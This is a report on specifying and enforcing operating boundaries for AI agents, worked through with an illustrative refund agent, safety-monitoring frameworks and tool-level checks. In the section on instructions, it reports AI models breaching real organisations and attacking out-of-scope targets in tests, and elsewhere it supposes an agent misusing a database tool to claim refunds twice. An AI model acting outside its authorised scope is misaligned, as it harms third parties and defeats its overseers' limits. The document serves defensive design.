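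Each category becomes a column in a hazard table, and assessors work through the combinations. In one of Khlaaf's example entries, a data labeller suffers mental distress after reading hateful material. A team that looked only at the finished product would probably miss that hazard. At the shop, an assessor considering the language entry might ask whether the agent rejects valid claims from customers who write imperfect English.

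The taxonomy helps identify who might be harmed and how, but much of it cannot serve as a boundary. For example, the shop should examine whether its agent treats customers of different races equally, but it must not make race a condition of service. The five categories also have no field for the largest permitted refund, the actions the agent may take or the check for each limit. Khlaaf invites organisations to add their own categories, and an agent with tools needs several.

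The World Economic Forum's template, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, is closer to a permit. An organisation completes one profile for each workflow, so the same agent needs a second profile if it takes on a second job. The profile has seven sections, shown here with illustrative entries for the shop:

| Section | What it records | Entry for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, boundaries, owner | Order questions and refunds of up to $200 |
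| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data, languages, jurisdictions | Signed-in customers, in English, with US delivery addresses |
| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions, with approvers | Refund for damage only with a photo |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical control behind each limit | Refund tool rejects $201 |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests required for release and for wider authority | Failure rate inside the envelope |
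| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Operating records and changes | Requests that staff took over |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorization cadence | Approvals and review dates | Names of the owner and the approver |

Sections A to C contain the envelope, and D contains most of its checks. The remaining sections record the evidence and the decisions, which the playbook ties to phase gates and re-authorisation triggers. Section C also calls for a register of consequential events, meaning actions with significant legal, financial, safety or similar effects. For each, the organisation notes whether it can reverse the action, who must approve it and where to escalate a problem. The shop would enter refunds there, since it may not get the money back.

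The profile covers authority much better than Khlaaf's taxonomy does. It also sets a demanding rule for section D that no critical boundary may depend solely on oversight by another AI system. Its main gap is that the organisation has to list in-scope and out-of-scope tasks, but the playbook gives no method for deciding which list a particular message belongs on. For example, the message "The heater arrived dented, is it still safe to use, or should I get a refund?" belongs on both lists.

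According to the World Economic Forum, Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation, sets different governance expectations for different deployment settings, particularly where no single party controls identity, authorisation and oversight. The playbook similarly distinguishes three levels: agents inside one organisation, agents from several organisations on a shared platform, and agents that interact across platforms with no central authority. The shop's agent is at the first level. If it began negotiating compensation with a courier company's agent, the envelope would need an entry on whose limits apply. The shop would still have to write the entries for the refund limit and the task, because knowing the setting does not determine either.

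There is little evidence that any of these templates works in practice. Khlaaf's paper contains only illustrative entries. The World Economic Forum based its profile on workshops and interviews with practitioners, calls it an "early contribution", and reports no results from an organisation that has used it. The Forum also cites no trial of Singapore's framework. The shop can reasonably use Khlaaf's categories to search for hazards and sections A to D of the profile to record limits, but it has no data showing that a completed template reduces failures.

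### Two vague entries and how to repair them

Suppose the first draft of the shop's envelope gives the agent's task as "customer queries". Almost anything a customer types fits this description, including the question about the recalled heater. Like "junctions" in a vehicle's ODD, the entry is too broad because it includes every subcategory.

If the envelope were written as "customer queries", the 3,000 monthly requests that the shop meant to exclude would count as inside. The detector would not divert them, so the agent would fail as often as it would with no detector. If there were no false alarms, the failure rate inside the envelope would rise from 0.1% to about 0.4%, and the shop would record the outside share as zero.

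A better entry reads: "Questions about the status of an order on the customer's account, and refund claims for items that are missing, damaged or not what the customer ordered." A reader still has to interpret each message but can now compare it with a short list, and anything not on the list goes to staff.

The second vague entry is "appropriate refunds". Everyone agrees with it, because "appropriate" is a verdict on a refund. Like an envelope of all the requests the agent answers correctly, it gives no condition that anyone can check beforehand. To repair the entry, the owner has to ask what would make a refund inappropriate and turn each answer into a limit:

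- The order is on the customer's account and is no more than 60 days old.
- The refund is no more than $200 and no more than the part of the price not yet refunded.
- The money goes back to the payment method used for the order.
- The item is missing, damaged or not the item ordered, and a claim for damage includes a photo that shows it.

A program can check the first three exactly. The fourth still needs judgement, but on a much narrower question than whether the refund as a whole is appropriate.

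### The shop agent's envelope

The complete envelope fits on a page. It covers an agent that answers signed-in customers' questions about their orders and settles refund claims of up to $200. The head of customer service owns the envelope, and the chief operating officer approves it. The envelope is restrictive, so any task, tool or payment it does not list is outside it. All entries are illustrative. A program can check rows marked "exact" by comparing recorded values, while rows marked "judgement" require a person or a model to interpret something.

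| Attribute | Limit | Check | On exit | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Customer has signed in | Website confirms the session | Ask the customer to sign in | Exact |
| Person served | Account holder only | Model looks for signs of a third party; staff review a sample | Hand over to staff | Judgement |
| Task | Permitted: order status; refund for a missing, damaged or wrong item | Model labels the message; staff review a sample | Ask one question, then hand over | Judgement |
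| Advice | Prohibited: product safety, health or law | Model labels the message; staff review a sample | Refuse and hand over | Judgement |
| Product | No item in the order is under recall | Program compares item numbers with the recall list | Hand over | Exact |
| Order | On this account, placed in the past 60 days | Program reads the order database | Hand over | Exact |
| Proof of damage | Conditional: photo shows the damage | Model examines the photo; staff review a sample | Ask for another photo, then hand over | Judgement |
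| Refund amount | Up to $200 and no more than the unrefunded price | Refund tool compares the amounts | Reject the call and hand over | Exact |
| Refund total | Up to $400 per account in 30 days | Refund tool adds up earlier refunds | Reject the call and hand over | Exact |
| Destination | Payment method used for the order | Refund tool compares the two | Reject the call and hand over | Exact |
| Tools | Order lookup and refund only | Software compares each call with a list | Block and log the call | Exact |
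| Data | This account's orders and deliveries; no card numbers | Lookup tool returns approved fields only | Block and log the call | Exact |
| Language | English | Program estimates the language | Hand over to staff who read it | Judgement |
| Jurisdiction | US delivery address | Program reads the order record | Hand over | Exact |
| System state | Order and payment systems respond within a set time | Program measures response times | Withdraw the affected tool | Exact |
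| Version | Approved model, instructions and tools | Software compares version numbers | Stop the agent | Exact |

A program can check eleven of the sixteen rows exactly, but an exact comparison does not guarantee that the records are true. A valid session shows that someone has signed in to the account, but that person might be the customer's teenage son on a shared laptop. A courier may have recorded a parcel as delivered after leaving it at the wrong house.

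The exact rows can limit the damage when a judgement row fails. Suppose the model misses that a customer is asking about her sister's parcel. If the sister ordered from her own account, the lookup tool will not return the order, so the agent cannot refund it. If the model accepts a misleading photo, the shop loses at most $200 on that claim and $400 on that account in a month.

The claim in the advice row has much weaker support. The agent can tell a customer that a heater is safe without using any tool, so the limits on refunds and data do not prevent this. The recall check helps only if the heater is in the order under discussion and the manufacturer has already announced the recall. If a customer asks about a heater bought elsewhere, the shop relies on a model to recognise the safety question, which does not meet the World Economic Forum's rule against depending solely on AI oversight.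 Staff may catch the mistake in their later review, but only after the customer has read the answer.

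## Drawing the boundary around requests in ordinary language

Five of the sixteen limits in the shop's envelope need judgement, and three of these (the person served, the task and the prohibited advice) depend on what a customer means. A narrower field would not remove the need for judgement. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for language models trained on one specialist subject, leaves open where the analysis of one type of beam ends and general structural mechanics begins, and what such a model should do with a query that only partly overlaps its subject.

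### Why ordinary language resists a boundary

The customer who asks whether a dented heater is still safe, or whether to get a refund, makes one prohibited request and one permitted request. The shop can send the safety question to staff and let the agent settle the refund. But if the customer writes "If it isn't safe, I want a refund", the refund depends on the answer to the safety question, so staff should handle both.

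Agents sometimes fail to split a message into its separate requests. *HoosierHelp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that help people find social services, includes a case where a cooperative user asks for public-safety help and food assistance, and the agent finishes without searching for food assistance. In a retail case from *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026), a customer wants several returns, changes to a pending order and tracking details. The agent treats these as one task and mixes up evidence from different orders, while a second version that handles them in stages keeps the orders apart. The shop should also count each part of a message as a separate request, or one reviewer will record the heater message as inside and another as outside.

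A customer can also use the envelope's own words to request a task outside it, as in "My gift card has gone missing, please refund it." The envelope permits refunds for missing items, but this customer received the card and then lost it. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a user asks a shop's support agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer. None of the agent's tools can issue a credit, although the request sounds like routine support work. A filter that looks for refund vocabulary would pass both requests.

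Some requests can't be placed inside or outside the envelope until someone looks up a fact. The same message, "My blender came with a cracked jug, can I have my money back?", is inside if the customer ordered the blender 59 days ago and outside if they ordered it 61 days ago. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in aviation, where limits on the whole system do not always line up with limits on the data that a learned component receives. The shop therefore needs a third label, "not yet known", and must let the agent look up the order before anyone decides.

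A lookup cannot settle every case. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses return scenarios built from Amazon's published policy, which accepts items in "unused condition". An order record shows the date of purchase, but not whether trying on a coat counts as use. When two people listed the plausible outcomes for ten of these scenarios, they disagreed substantially.

Requests also change over the course of a conversation. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a study of agents that invent facts or actions, notes that real users ask follow-up questions that go beyond a single well-scoped instruction. Suppose a customer asks the shop where her heater is, then reports that it arrived with a dent and claims a refund. While she waits for the money, she asks whether she can run the heater on low, and then writes, "And overnight?" A check of only her first message would find an ordinary question about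 an order, and her last message has no clear subject on its own, so whoever decides the scope has to read each new message together with the conversation before it.

A conversation can leave the envelope even if each step is permitted. Cao (2026) found such a case in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy, and describes it in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*. The airline policy bars changes to basic economy flights but allows passengers to upgrade their cabin and to change flights in the higher cabins. It does not specify whether a passenger may upgrade in order to change a flight. Some agents tried this and others refused, and Cao considers both readings defensible.

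The shop's envelope has a gap of this kind. It allows refunds of up to $200 each and $400 per account in 30 days. A customer with a torn $320 coat could ask for $200 today and the remaining $120 tomorrow, and both refunds would pass every check. If the shop meant staff to handle any claim above $200, the limit should read "up to $200 per claim".

### A catalogue of tasks with a written rule

The most direct way to draw the boundary is to list the tasks and give examples on each side of the line. Borderline examples are the most useful ones because they record decisions that reviewers would otherwise make differently. Part of the shop's catalogue might look like this (all entries are illustrative):

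| Task | Inside | Outside | Borderline, with the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | "Where is my parcel?" | "Send it to my office instead." | "Will it come by Friday?" Inside, but the agent may only repeat the courier's estimate |
| Refund: missing | "I ordered four mugs and got two." | "I lost my gift card." | "It says delivered, but I haven't got it." Inside |
| Refund: damaged | "The sleeve was torn when I opened the box." | "The jacket doesn't suit me." | "The sleeve tore the second time I wore it." Outside, because the damage came after delivery |
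| Refund: wrong item | "I ordered blue and got green." | "I ordered the wrong size." | "It's smaller than it looked in the photo." Outside, because the item matches the order |

Examples cannot cover every message, so the catalogue also needs a rule for deciding new cases. The shop's rule could be:

1. Split the message into separate requests, and keep them together only if one depends on another.
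2. Decide what the customer wants done, whatever words the customer uses.
3. Look up any fact on which a limit depends before deciding.
4. Decide again after every message, using the whole conversation.
5. If the scope is still unclear after one question to the customer, treat the request as outside.

A catalogue is easy to start, and anyone at the shop can read it, including the approver. Maintaining it takes more work, because new products and policies bring new cases. Examples can also mislead the agent. *PolicyBank* (2026) describes an agent treating a policy's examples as a complete list when the policy's author meant them as illustrations. The shop's agent might refuse a claim for a cracked plate because the catalogue mentions only a torn sleeve.

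Adding an example after every dispute can introduce contradictions. τ³-bench, a later version of the benchmark that Cao audited, revised the tasks where the airline policy had been unclear but did not change the policy. It set opposite answers for two tasks that depended on the same question about upgrading first. Cao argues that one clarifying sentence in the policy would settle both tasks and any future ones. The shop should likewise amend the rule first and then add an example.

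A model may also misapply a clear rule. *GUIDEBENCH* (Diao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 language models on 1,272 tasks with written rules from particular fields, and some of these rules conflicted with common sense. The best model was right 87% of the time. GPT-4o reached 86% with the rules and 81% without them, so on most tasks it would have given the expected answer anyway. Current models probably do better, but the same comparison can be used to test the shop agent's scope rule. If the agent decides scope just as well without the rule, the test requests were too easy to show whether it follows the rule.

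### Translating requests into typed tasks

Another approach leaves the customer's wording unrestricted and sets limits on what the software makes of it. A model translates each request into one of a few typed tasks, which are forms with named fields. The shop could define three:

- OrderStatus(order)
- RefundClaim(order, item, reason, amount), where the reason is missing, damaged or wrong item
- Other

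The translator turns "Two of my four mugs never came, that's $24" into RefundClaim(this order, mugs, missing, $24). A program can then compare the fields with the limits in the envelope, and the shop can test the full range of values for each field. Anything labelled "Other" goes to staff. Without this third type, the translator would have to fit every message into one of the other two. Dialogue systems have long used closed lists of intents in this way. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) studies one such deployed system, which handles tens of thousands of interactions a day.

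Park (2026), in *Agentic Problem Frames*, gives a theoretical case for this kind of translation. The paper builds on Michael Jackson's work in software engineering, which separates the requirement R (what should become true in the world), the specification S (what the machine does) and domain knowledge K (facts about the world). Engineers try to show that S and K together imply R. Park argues that nobody can fix S for an agent at design time, because requests such as "Prepare for my business trip to Busan next week" are incomplete. The agent therefore has to produce a specification S_t when it receives a request, by combining the request with context such as company travel rules and the traveller's past preferences.

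An "Agentic Job Description" limits what that specification may contain. The job description records the agent's mission, workplace, scope, operational context and method of evaluation. Park's travel agent may make provisional bookings and submit draft payments within company limits, but it must block an unauthorised business-class ticket. After acting, it checks that the e-ticket has arrived, asks the traveller to approve the itinerary and stores the confirmed result for next time.

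Park does not define a closed list of task types, so the shop would have to add one. His evidence is two cases worked through on paper, the travel agent and a factory equipment manager, with no measurements. He calls them a "conceptual proof" and asks for partners to test the framework in practice. He also writes that a formula proves the agent will converge on its requirement as confirmed knowledge accumulates, but the formula only restates that conclusion and includes no condition that would make each cycle bring the agent closer. Suppose the shop's agent translates the lost gift card as RefundClaim(gift card order, gift card, missing, $50). The form is valid, each field can pass its limit, and the customer will gladly confirm that the refund arrived, so the agent would store the mistake as a success.

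*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for a related design, in which a model turns a message into a list of operations, one for each result the user wants. Every operation names a tool from a fixed catalogue and points to the words in the conversation that support it. The model separately lists requests that no tool can serve. Ordinary software then plans the tool calls and checks each one before it runs. The model has to cite a source for values such as order numbers, either in the conversation or in an earlier tool response, and cannot make them up.

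On the 114 retail tasks in τ²-bench, this method raised the success rate by 8.8 to 14.0 percentage points across three models, compared with a standard agent. The largest gain was from 47.4% to 61.4%. That gain shrank by 7.9 points when the language model wrote the plans instead, so much of the improvement probably came from better planning. The experiment did not score decisions about scope separately, and Shrestha and colleagues have not audited how often their system misreads a request. With the same model, the method used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens per task as the standard agent, which raises the running cost.

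A list of requests that no tool can serve also differs from a list of requests outside the envelope. The first list would include the goodwill credit, but it could miss the lost gift card, because the refund tool can pay out that money. Advice about the heater needs no tool, and Shrestha and colleagues do not constrain the agent's final reply. Typed tasks therefore suit the part of the envelope that concerns refunds. For advice, the shop has to limit what the agent may write as well as which form it fills in.

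Translating a request into a form can also discard a detail that matters. "My sister's parcel never came" may become a refund claim with the reason "missing" and no mention of the sister. A reviewer who sees only the completed form would find nothing wrong, so the shop should keep the original message with the form and compare the two in a sample of cases.

### Learning the boundary from recorded data

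Both methods so far require someone to write down the tasks. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, instead derive an ODD from records of past operation. They describe each recorded condition by a set of numbers, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed, and treat it as a point in space. The method works as follows:

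1. Collect points that are known to be inside the ODD, along with any that are known to be outside.
2. Give each inside point i an affinity function α_i(x), which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 as x moves away.
3. Combine these functions into one: α(x) = 1 − (1 − α_1(x))(1 − α_2(x))…(1 − α_N(x)).
4. Wherever a known outside point scores too high, shrink the influence of the nearby inside points until it no longer does.
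5. Count a new condition x as inside if α(x) reaches a threshold, chosen on separate inside data so that it wrongly excludes only a set share of them.

For example, if a new condition has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two recorded points and almost none to the rest, its combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, the condition would count as inside the domain.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose ODDs they already knew. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method classified as inside the ODD were inside it. But at the calibrated thresholds it identified only 59% of the inside conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the ODD. An equally cautious boundary at the shop would rarely admit an outside request, but it would send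 much of the permitted work to staff.

The method may not transfer to text, because it needs continuous numbers and a meaningful distance between inputs, and a customer's message has neither. A language model can convert a message into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that messages with similar content tend to lie close together. But "Is the heater I ordered on its way?" and "Is the heater I ordered safe?" ask for different things. Because they share most of their words and their subject, they could easily lie closer together than two refund claims written in different styles. Embeddings also usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while the simulated tests used at most twelve.

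The method also requires that no point be both inside and outside. The message about the cracked blender breaks this rule because the same text is inside on day 59 and outside on day 61. The shop could add the order's age as another number, but it already has an exact limit on age. Christensen and colleagues also excluded neural networks as detectors, because a learned detector would need its own training, safety argument and ODD. An embedding model is also learned, so it would raise the same problem.

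Finally, recorded data show what has happened, but the shop still has to decide what to allow. Christensen and colleagues state that their region reflects where data are dense, not which conditions are safe. If hundreds of customers have asked about heater safety, their questions form a dense region, and the method can exclude them only after somebody labels them as outside the domain. Past requests are more useful to the shop for finding tasks that the catalogue omits. A group of 300 similar messages that fit none of its entries would be a good reason to add one.

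### Testing whether reviewers draw the same line

However the shop draws its boundary, it can check whether people are able to apply it. Suppose two reviewers separately label the same 200 requests using the written envelope. Each marks 20 as outside, and they agree on 12 of those (illustrative figures):

| | B: inside | B: outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: inside | 172 | 8 | 180 |
| A: outside | 8 | 12 | 20 |
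| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

They agree on 184 of the 200 requests, or 92%. That sounds high, but most requests are plainly inside, and two people who labelled at random would also agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Each reviewer calls 10% of the requests "outside". By chance, both would say "outside" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of requests and "inside" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so p_e is 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the reviewers achieved a little over half of the possible improvement on chance.

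The two reviewers agreed on only 12 (43%) of the 28 requests that at least one of them judged to be outside the domain.

This limits what the shop can learn about its detector. A detector that reproduced reviewer A's labels exactly would, when scored against reviewer B's, miss 8 of 20 outside requests, a miss rate of 40%, and wrongly divert 8 of 180 inside ones, a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. The shop's assumed miss rate of 20% means little while disagreement between two careful reviewers can by itself produce a rate twice as high.

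Borkakoty and colleagues found a similar pattern when three experts rated retail conversations on five-point scales. Pairs of experts came within one point of each other 72% of the time, yet most kappa values showed agreement no better than chance. The experts were rating the quality of the conversations and their outcomes, not their scope, but the results show that raw agreement can look high even when kappa is poor.

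If the outside share is 3%, a random sample of 200 requests would contain only about six from outside, so the shop has to add extra requests from near the boundary. It then cannot use this sample to estimate the outside share. Kappa also changes with the mix of requests, so the shop should compare values only between samples drawn in the same way. Even then, the 95% interval with 200 requests is very roughly 0.35 to 0.77, so a rise from 0.56 to 0.65 after a redraft could be luck.

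The 16 disagreements are worth more than the kappa value because they show which sentences to rewrite. Reviewers should note the clause behind each label. If both cite the same clause and reach different answers, its wording is probably vague, and if neither can cite one, the envelope has a gap. Suppose the disagreements fall into these groups:

- **Six concern gifts**, such as "The scarf I sent my sister never came." The envelope serves the "account holder only", which one reviewer took to exclude items delivered to somebody else. A better entry is: "The account holder may claim for any order on the account, whoever received it. Nobody may claim for an order on another account."
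- **Five concern compensation for late delivery.** The envelope never mentions it, so one reviewer treated it as part of order status. The owner should list it as outside.
- **Three depend on the order record**, which the reviewers could not see. The wording can stay, but reviewers need the record.
- **Two are slips**, in which a reviewer misread the message. These need no redraft either.

Cao offers four tests that can find such gaps before anyone labels a request: whether a clause covers the situation, handles edge cases, combines clearly with other clauses, and states everything it relies on. Late delivery fails the first test, the sister's scarf the second, and the $320 coat the third. "Damaged" fails the fourth because the shop meant damaged on arrival but did not say so. Using only the policy text, Cao's audit found 15 loopholes in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. Checks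 inside the retail tools stopped any agent from acting on those two.

After redrafting, the reviewers should label a new set of requests, because they will remember their arguments about the old one. If they still disagree about some type of request, the owner can declare that whole type outside the boundary and accept the extra work for staff. High agreement shows that people can apply the boundary, but not that it is in the right place. For example, two reviewers could agree that questions about heater safety are inside when they should be outside.

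### Whether anyone can specify the domain

A more basic objection is that an ODD for an agent requires a full specification, and engineers use learned models precisely because they cannot write one. Dario and colleagues argue that, in most cases, people turn to machine learning because no operational domain is available that they could specify well, and a model can learn from examples instead. If the shop could list every refund conversation in advance, it could write ordinary software and would not need an agent.

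But an envelope only has to define where a claim applies, not what correct behaviour is. Anyone can limit a claim about a driverless car to "motorways, by day", even though nobody can write rules that recognise a pedestrian from the pixels of a camera image. Likewise, the shop can state that the agent handles damaged items on a customer's own orders, although it cannot specify the best answer to an angry customer whose birthday present arrived broken. Dario and colleagues partly accept this, since they say engineers can state operating conditions for a whole system in terms of variables such as position, speed and weather.

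The reply works for the eleven limits that a program can check exactly. It also means the shop does not have to give the agent rules for hard decisions. Borkakoty and colleagues point out that companies handle conflicts between customer satisfaction, profit and regulation through staff discretion, escalation and precedent. The shop can place cases that need this discretion outside the envelope, as long as it can recognise them.

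The envelope can list the permitted types of request, but recognising them is harder. Deciding that "And overnight?" is a question about product safety requires understanding the conversation, and nobody could write rules for that. The envelope still helps, because deciding whether a request is of a permitted type is usually easier than giving a good answer, and the shop can measure how consistently people do it. But a learned model will have to make that decision for most live requests, so the claim about the agent will depend on another component that has no full specification.

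The reply is weaker still for an agent with a very broad purpose, such as an assistant that helps office staff with whatever they need. Its owner has no short list of tasks to sort into those inside the boundary and those outside it. The owner can still limit the users, data and tools, and then make a claim about which records the assistant can change, but a claim about the quality of its advice would have no comparable boundary.

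## Enforcing limits on tools, data and actions

An organisation can state a limit in its agent's instructions or build it into the system. If the shop only writes "never refund more than $200" in the instructions, the model may still propose a refund of $250. If the refund tool rejects every call above $200, nothing a customer types can change the outcome. Eleven of the sixteen limits in the shop's envelope are exact enough to build in. Carmakers faced the same choice years earlier, and US crash investigators have documented the consequences.

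### Driver assistance outside its intended conditions

In 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot hit a truck in Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but it is an SAE Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road at all times. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Autopilot had worked as designed and that the design contributed to the crash (Fortune, 2017). Drivers could go for long periods without steering or watching the road, contrary to Tesla's own warnings.

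The driver had also used Autopilot outside its ODD. According to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the board then asked six carmakers to build in safeguards that limit such systems "to those conditions for which they were designed", and asked NHTSA, the regulator, to develop a way to verify this. By 2021 it had rated five carmakers' responses acceptable and Tesla's unacceptable.

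Tesla had replied that "ODD limits are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because the driver decides where to use them. The argument has some force because a Level 2 car has a responsible person at the wheel. But people supervise badly when a system nearly always works, and a built-in limit matters most when the driver is not paying attention. The argument is even weaker for the shop, where nobody watches most of the agent's conversations.

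NHTSA answered that it had no plans for such a method and would use its enforcement powers if it found incidents in which a system "did not perform as designed". Autopilot had performed as designed at Williston, so that criterion would not have covered the crash that prompted the recommendation. In March 2019, a very similar fatal Autopilot crash happened in Delray Beach, Florida, and the NTSB named NHTSA's inaction as a contributing factor.

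NHTSA's findings later moved closer to the NTSB's. The agency opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes, according to The Washington Times (2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* quotes the agency's conclusion that a "weak driver engagement system was not appropriate for Autopilot's permissive operating capabilities".

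Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot in December 2023. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, about 99%, had been remedied. That figure does not show whether the remedy works, which NHTSA began investigating separately in 2024.

Ford did build in a limit. Its BlueCruise system allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways, and the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) praises this because it does not rely on drivers to comply. Yet the report is about two crashes in 2024 that killed three people, and both Fords were in hands-free mode on permitted highways. The drivers were distracted and one had been drinking, but the investigators also found gaps in what Ford had built:

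- One car was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. Ford had made the function that follows speed limits optional, and even when engaged it can let drivers cruise at up to 20 mph over the limit.
- Hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph. Above 65 mph, however, Ford's cruise control deliberately does not slow down for stationary vehicles, because Ford was concerned about false alarms. Both cars were going faster than 70 mph when they hit stationary vehicles.
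- A second mode, which requires hands on the wheel, has no restriction on road type and works at up to 113 mph.

The NTSB concluded that the US has no federal guidance on how to build Level 2 systems. It asked the Department of Transportation to write guidance that includes maximum speeds based on what the whole system can do. The journalist David Shepardson reported that, in spring 2026, NHTSA had three investigations of BlueCruise pending and said it would review the recommendations.

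A built-in limit controls only what it measures, and it helps only if the designers have evidence for the value they chose. If the shop had tested its agent on refunds of up to $50, a perfectly enforced cap of $200 would have the same weakness as Ford's 80 mph limit.

### Why instructions are not enough

Instructions tell an agent what its limits are but do not enforce them, and events in 2026 suggest that they do not reliably keep an agent in scope. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, 2026). In September, the UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, attacked simulated targets outside its scope in 29.2% of runs (The Next Web, 2026). The same month, Reuters (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI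 had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

All three cases come from tests of highly capable models, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent that answers questions about parcels would fail. They are still a good reason not to rest a safety claim on the model's obedience. The Anthropic case also shows that limits outside the model can fail when people set them up wrongly.

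The shop should still put its limits in the instructions, because this reduces the number of calls that the tools reject. Instructions are also one of the few controls available for safety advice about a heater, because giving that advice needs no tool. But where there is a choice, the World Economic Forum recommends relying on controls that an organisation can observe and enforce at the system level, such as restrictions on tools.

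### What a program can check exactly

Because ordinary software runs every call that the model proposes, a program can check the call first and enforce several kinds of limit:

- **Which tools exist.** The shop connects only order lookup and refunds. If a customer persuades the model to change a delivery address, the model has no tool that can do it.
- **Which values a call may contain.** The refund tool rejects $201. The safest field is one that the model cannot fill in at all. Refunds go back to the original payment method, so the tool can read it from the order record and needs no field for a card number.
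- **Whose data the agent can read.** The lookup tool takes the account from the customer's login session. If the model supplied the account number, a customer could simply type somebody else's.
- **How much the agent can spend, and how often.** The shop allows $400 per account in 30 days. A fraudster with 500 accounts could still collect $200,000, so the shop also needs a daily limit across all accounts. The World Economic Forum suggests similar caps on an agent's running costs, because repeated planning and tool calls can produce an unexpected bill.
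- **How many steps the agent can take before a checkpoint.** This corresponds to H in the autonomy envelope of Bensalem and colleagues. For example, the software could pause the agent after ten tool calls in one conversation until a member of staff has looked at it.

These checks work only if the agent has no other route to the money or the data. Suppose the shop's developers gave the agent a general tool for running database commands, for convenience during testing. The agent could then mark a refunded order as unrefunded and claim the money again, and the refund tool's checks would pass. The World Economic Forum treats controls as complete only when nobody can bypass them in normal operation.

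### One refund from proposal to payment

The customer whose $80 jacket arrived with a torn sleeve has signed in and attached a photo, and the agent has looked up the order.

1. The model outputs a proposed call with four values: the order number, the jacket, the reason "damaged" and the amount, $80. No money has moved.
2. The software confirms that the refund tool is on the approved list and takes the account from the login session.
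3. The refund tool checks the call against the order and payment records.
4. If every check passes, the tool pays $80 to the card used for the order and records the refund.
5. The software returns the result to the model, which tells the customer.

The rule behind the third and fourth steps could look like this:

```
WHEN the model proposes refund(order, item, reason, amount)

  account = the account signed in to this session
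  REFUSE unless reason is "missing", "damaged" or "wrong item"
  IF reason is "damaged": REFUSE unless a photo has passed the photo check

  LOCK the account's refund record
    REFUSE unless order belongs to account and contains item
    REFUSE unless order is at most 60 days old
    REFUSE unless order has a US delivery address
    REFUSE unless every item in order is clear of recalls
    REFUSE unless amount is more than $0
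    REFUSE unless amount + earlier refunds for item <= $200
    REFUSE unless amount + earlier refunds for item <= price paid for item
    REFUSE unless amount + account's refunds in past 30 days <= $400
    PAY amount to the payment method used for order
    RECORD the refund
  UNLOCK

ON REFUSE: pay nothing, release any lock, log the call, return the failed check
```

If the model proposed a $250 refund for a coat, the tool would refuse and pay nothing, because the limit is $200. The fallback determines what the agent does after a refusal. The limit also counts earlier refunds for the same item, so a customer can no longer get around it by splitting the claim for the torn $320 coat.

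The wording "refuse unless" matters when information is missing. If the order database does not respond, the tool cannot confirm that the order belongs to the account, so it refuses. A rule worded "refuse if the order belongs to someone else" might let the payment through.

The lock prevents two conversations from using the same allowance. Suppose an account has already received $250 in refunds, and the customer asks for $150 in each of two chat windows at once. Without a lock, both checks could read $250, find that $400 is within the limit and approve the refund, bringing the total to $550. With the lock, the second check waits and then reads $400.

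### AgentSpec, a language for such rules

A shop with one refund tool can write its rule directly into the tool, but an organisation with many agents may want a common format that its risk staff can read. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) proposes a small language for this purpose. Each rule names an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and a response if they all hold. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer triggers the rule, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user for confirmation.

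AgentSpec can respond by stopping the agent, asking a person, running a predefined action, or having the model examine its own plan. The last option returns the decision to the model, so it is not a built-in limit. AgentSpec connects to LangChain, a common framework for building agents, and can apply rules before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes.

AgentSpec is permissive by default, because an action goes ahead unless some rule applies to it. The shop's envelope is restrictive, so it would need a rule that catches everything else:

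```
rule @unlisted_tool
trigger before_action
check !is_approved_tool
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A developer still has to write the function `is_approved_tool`, and the rule is only as good as that function.

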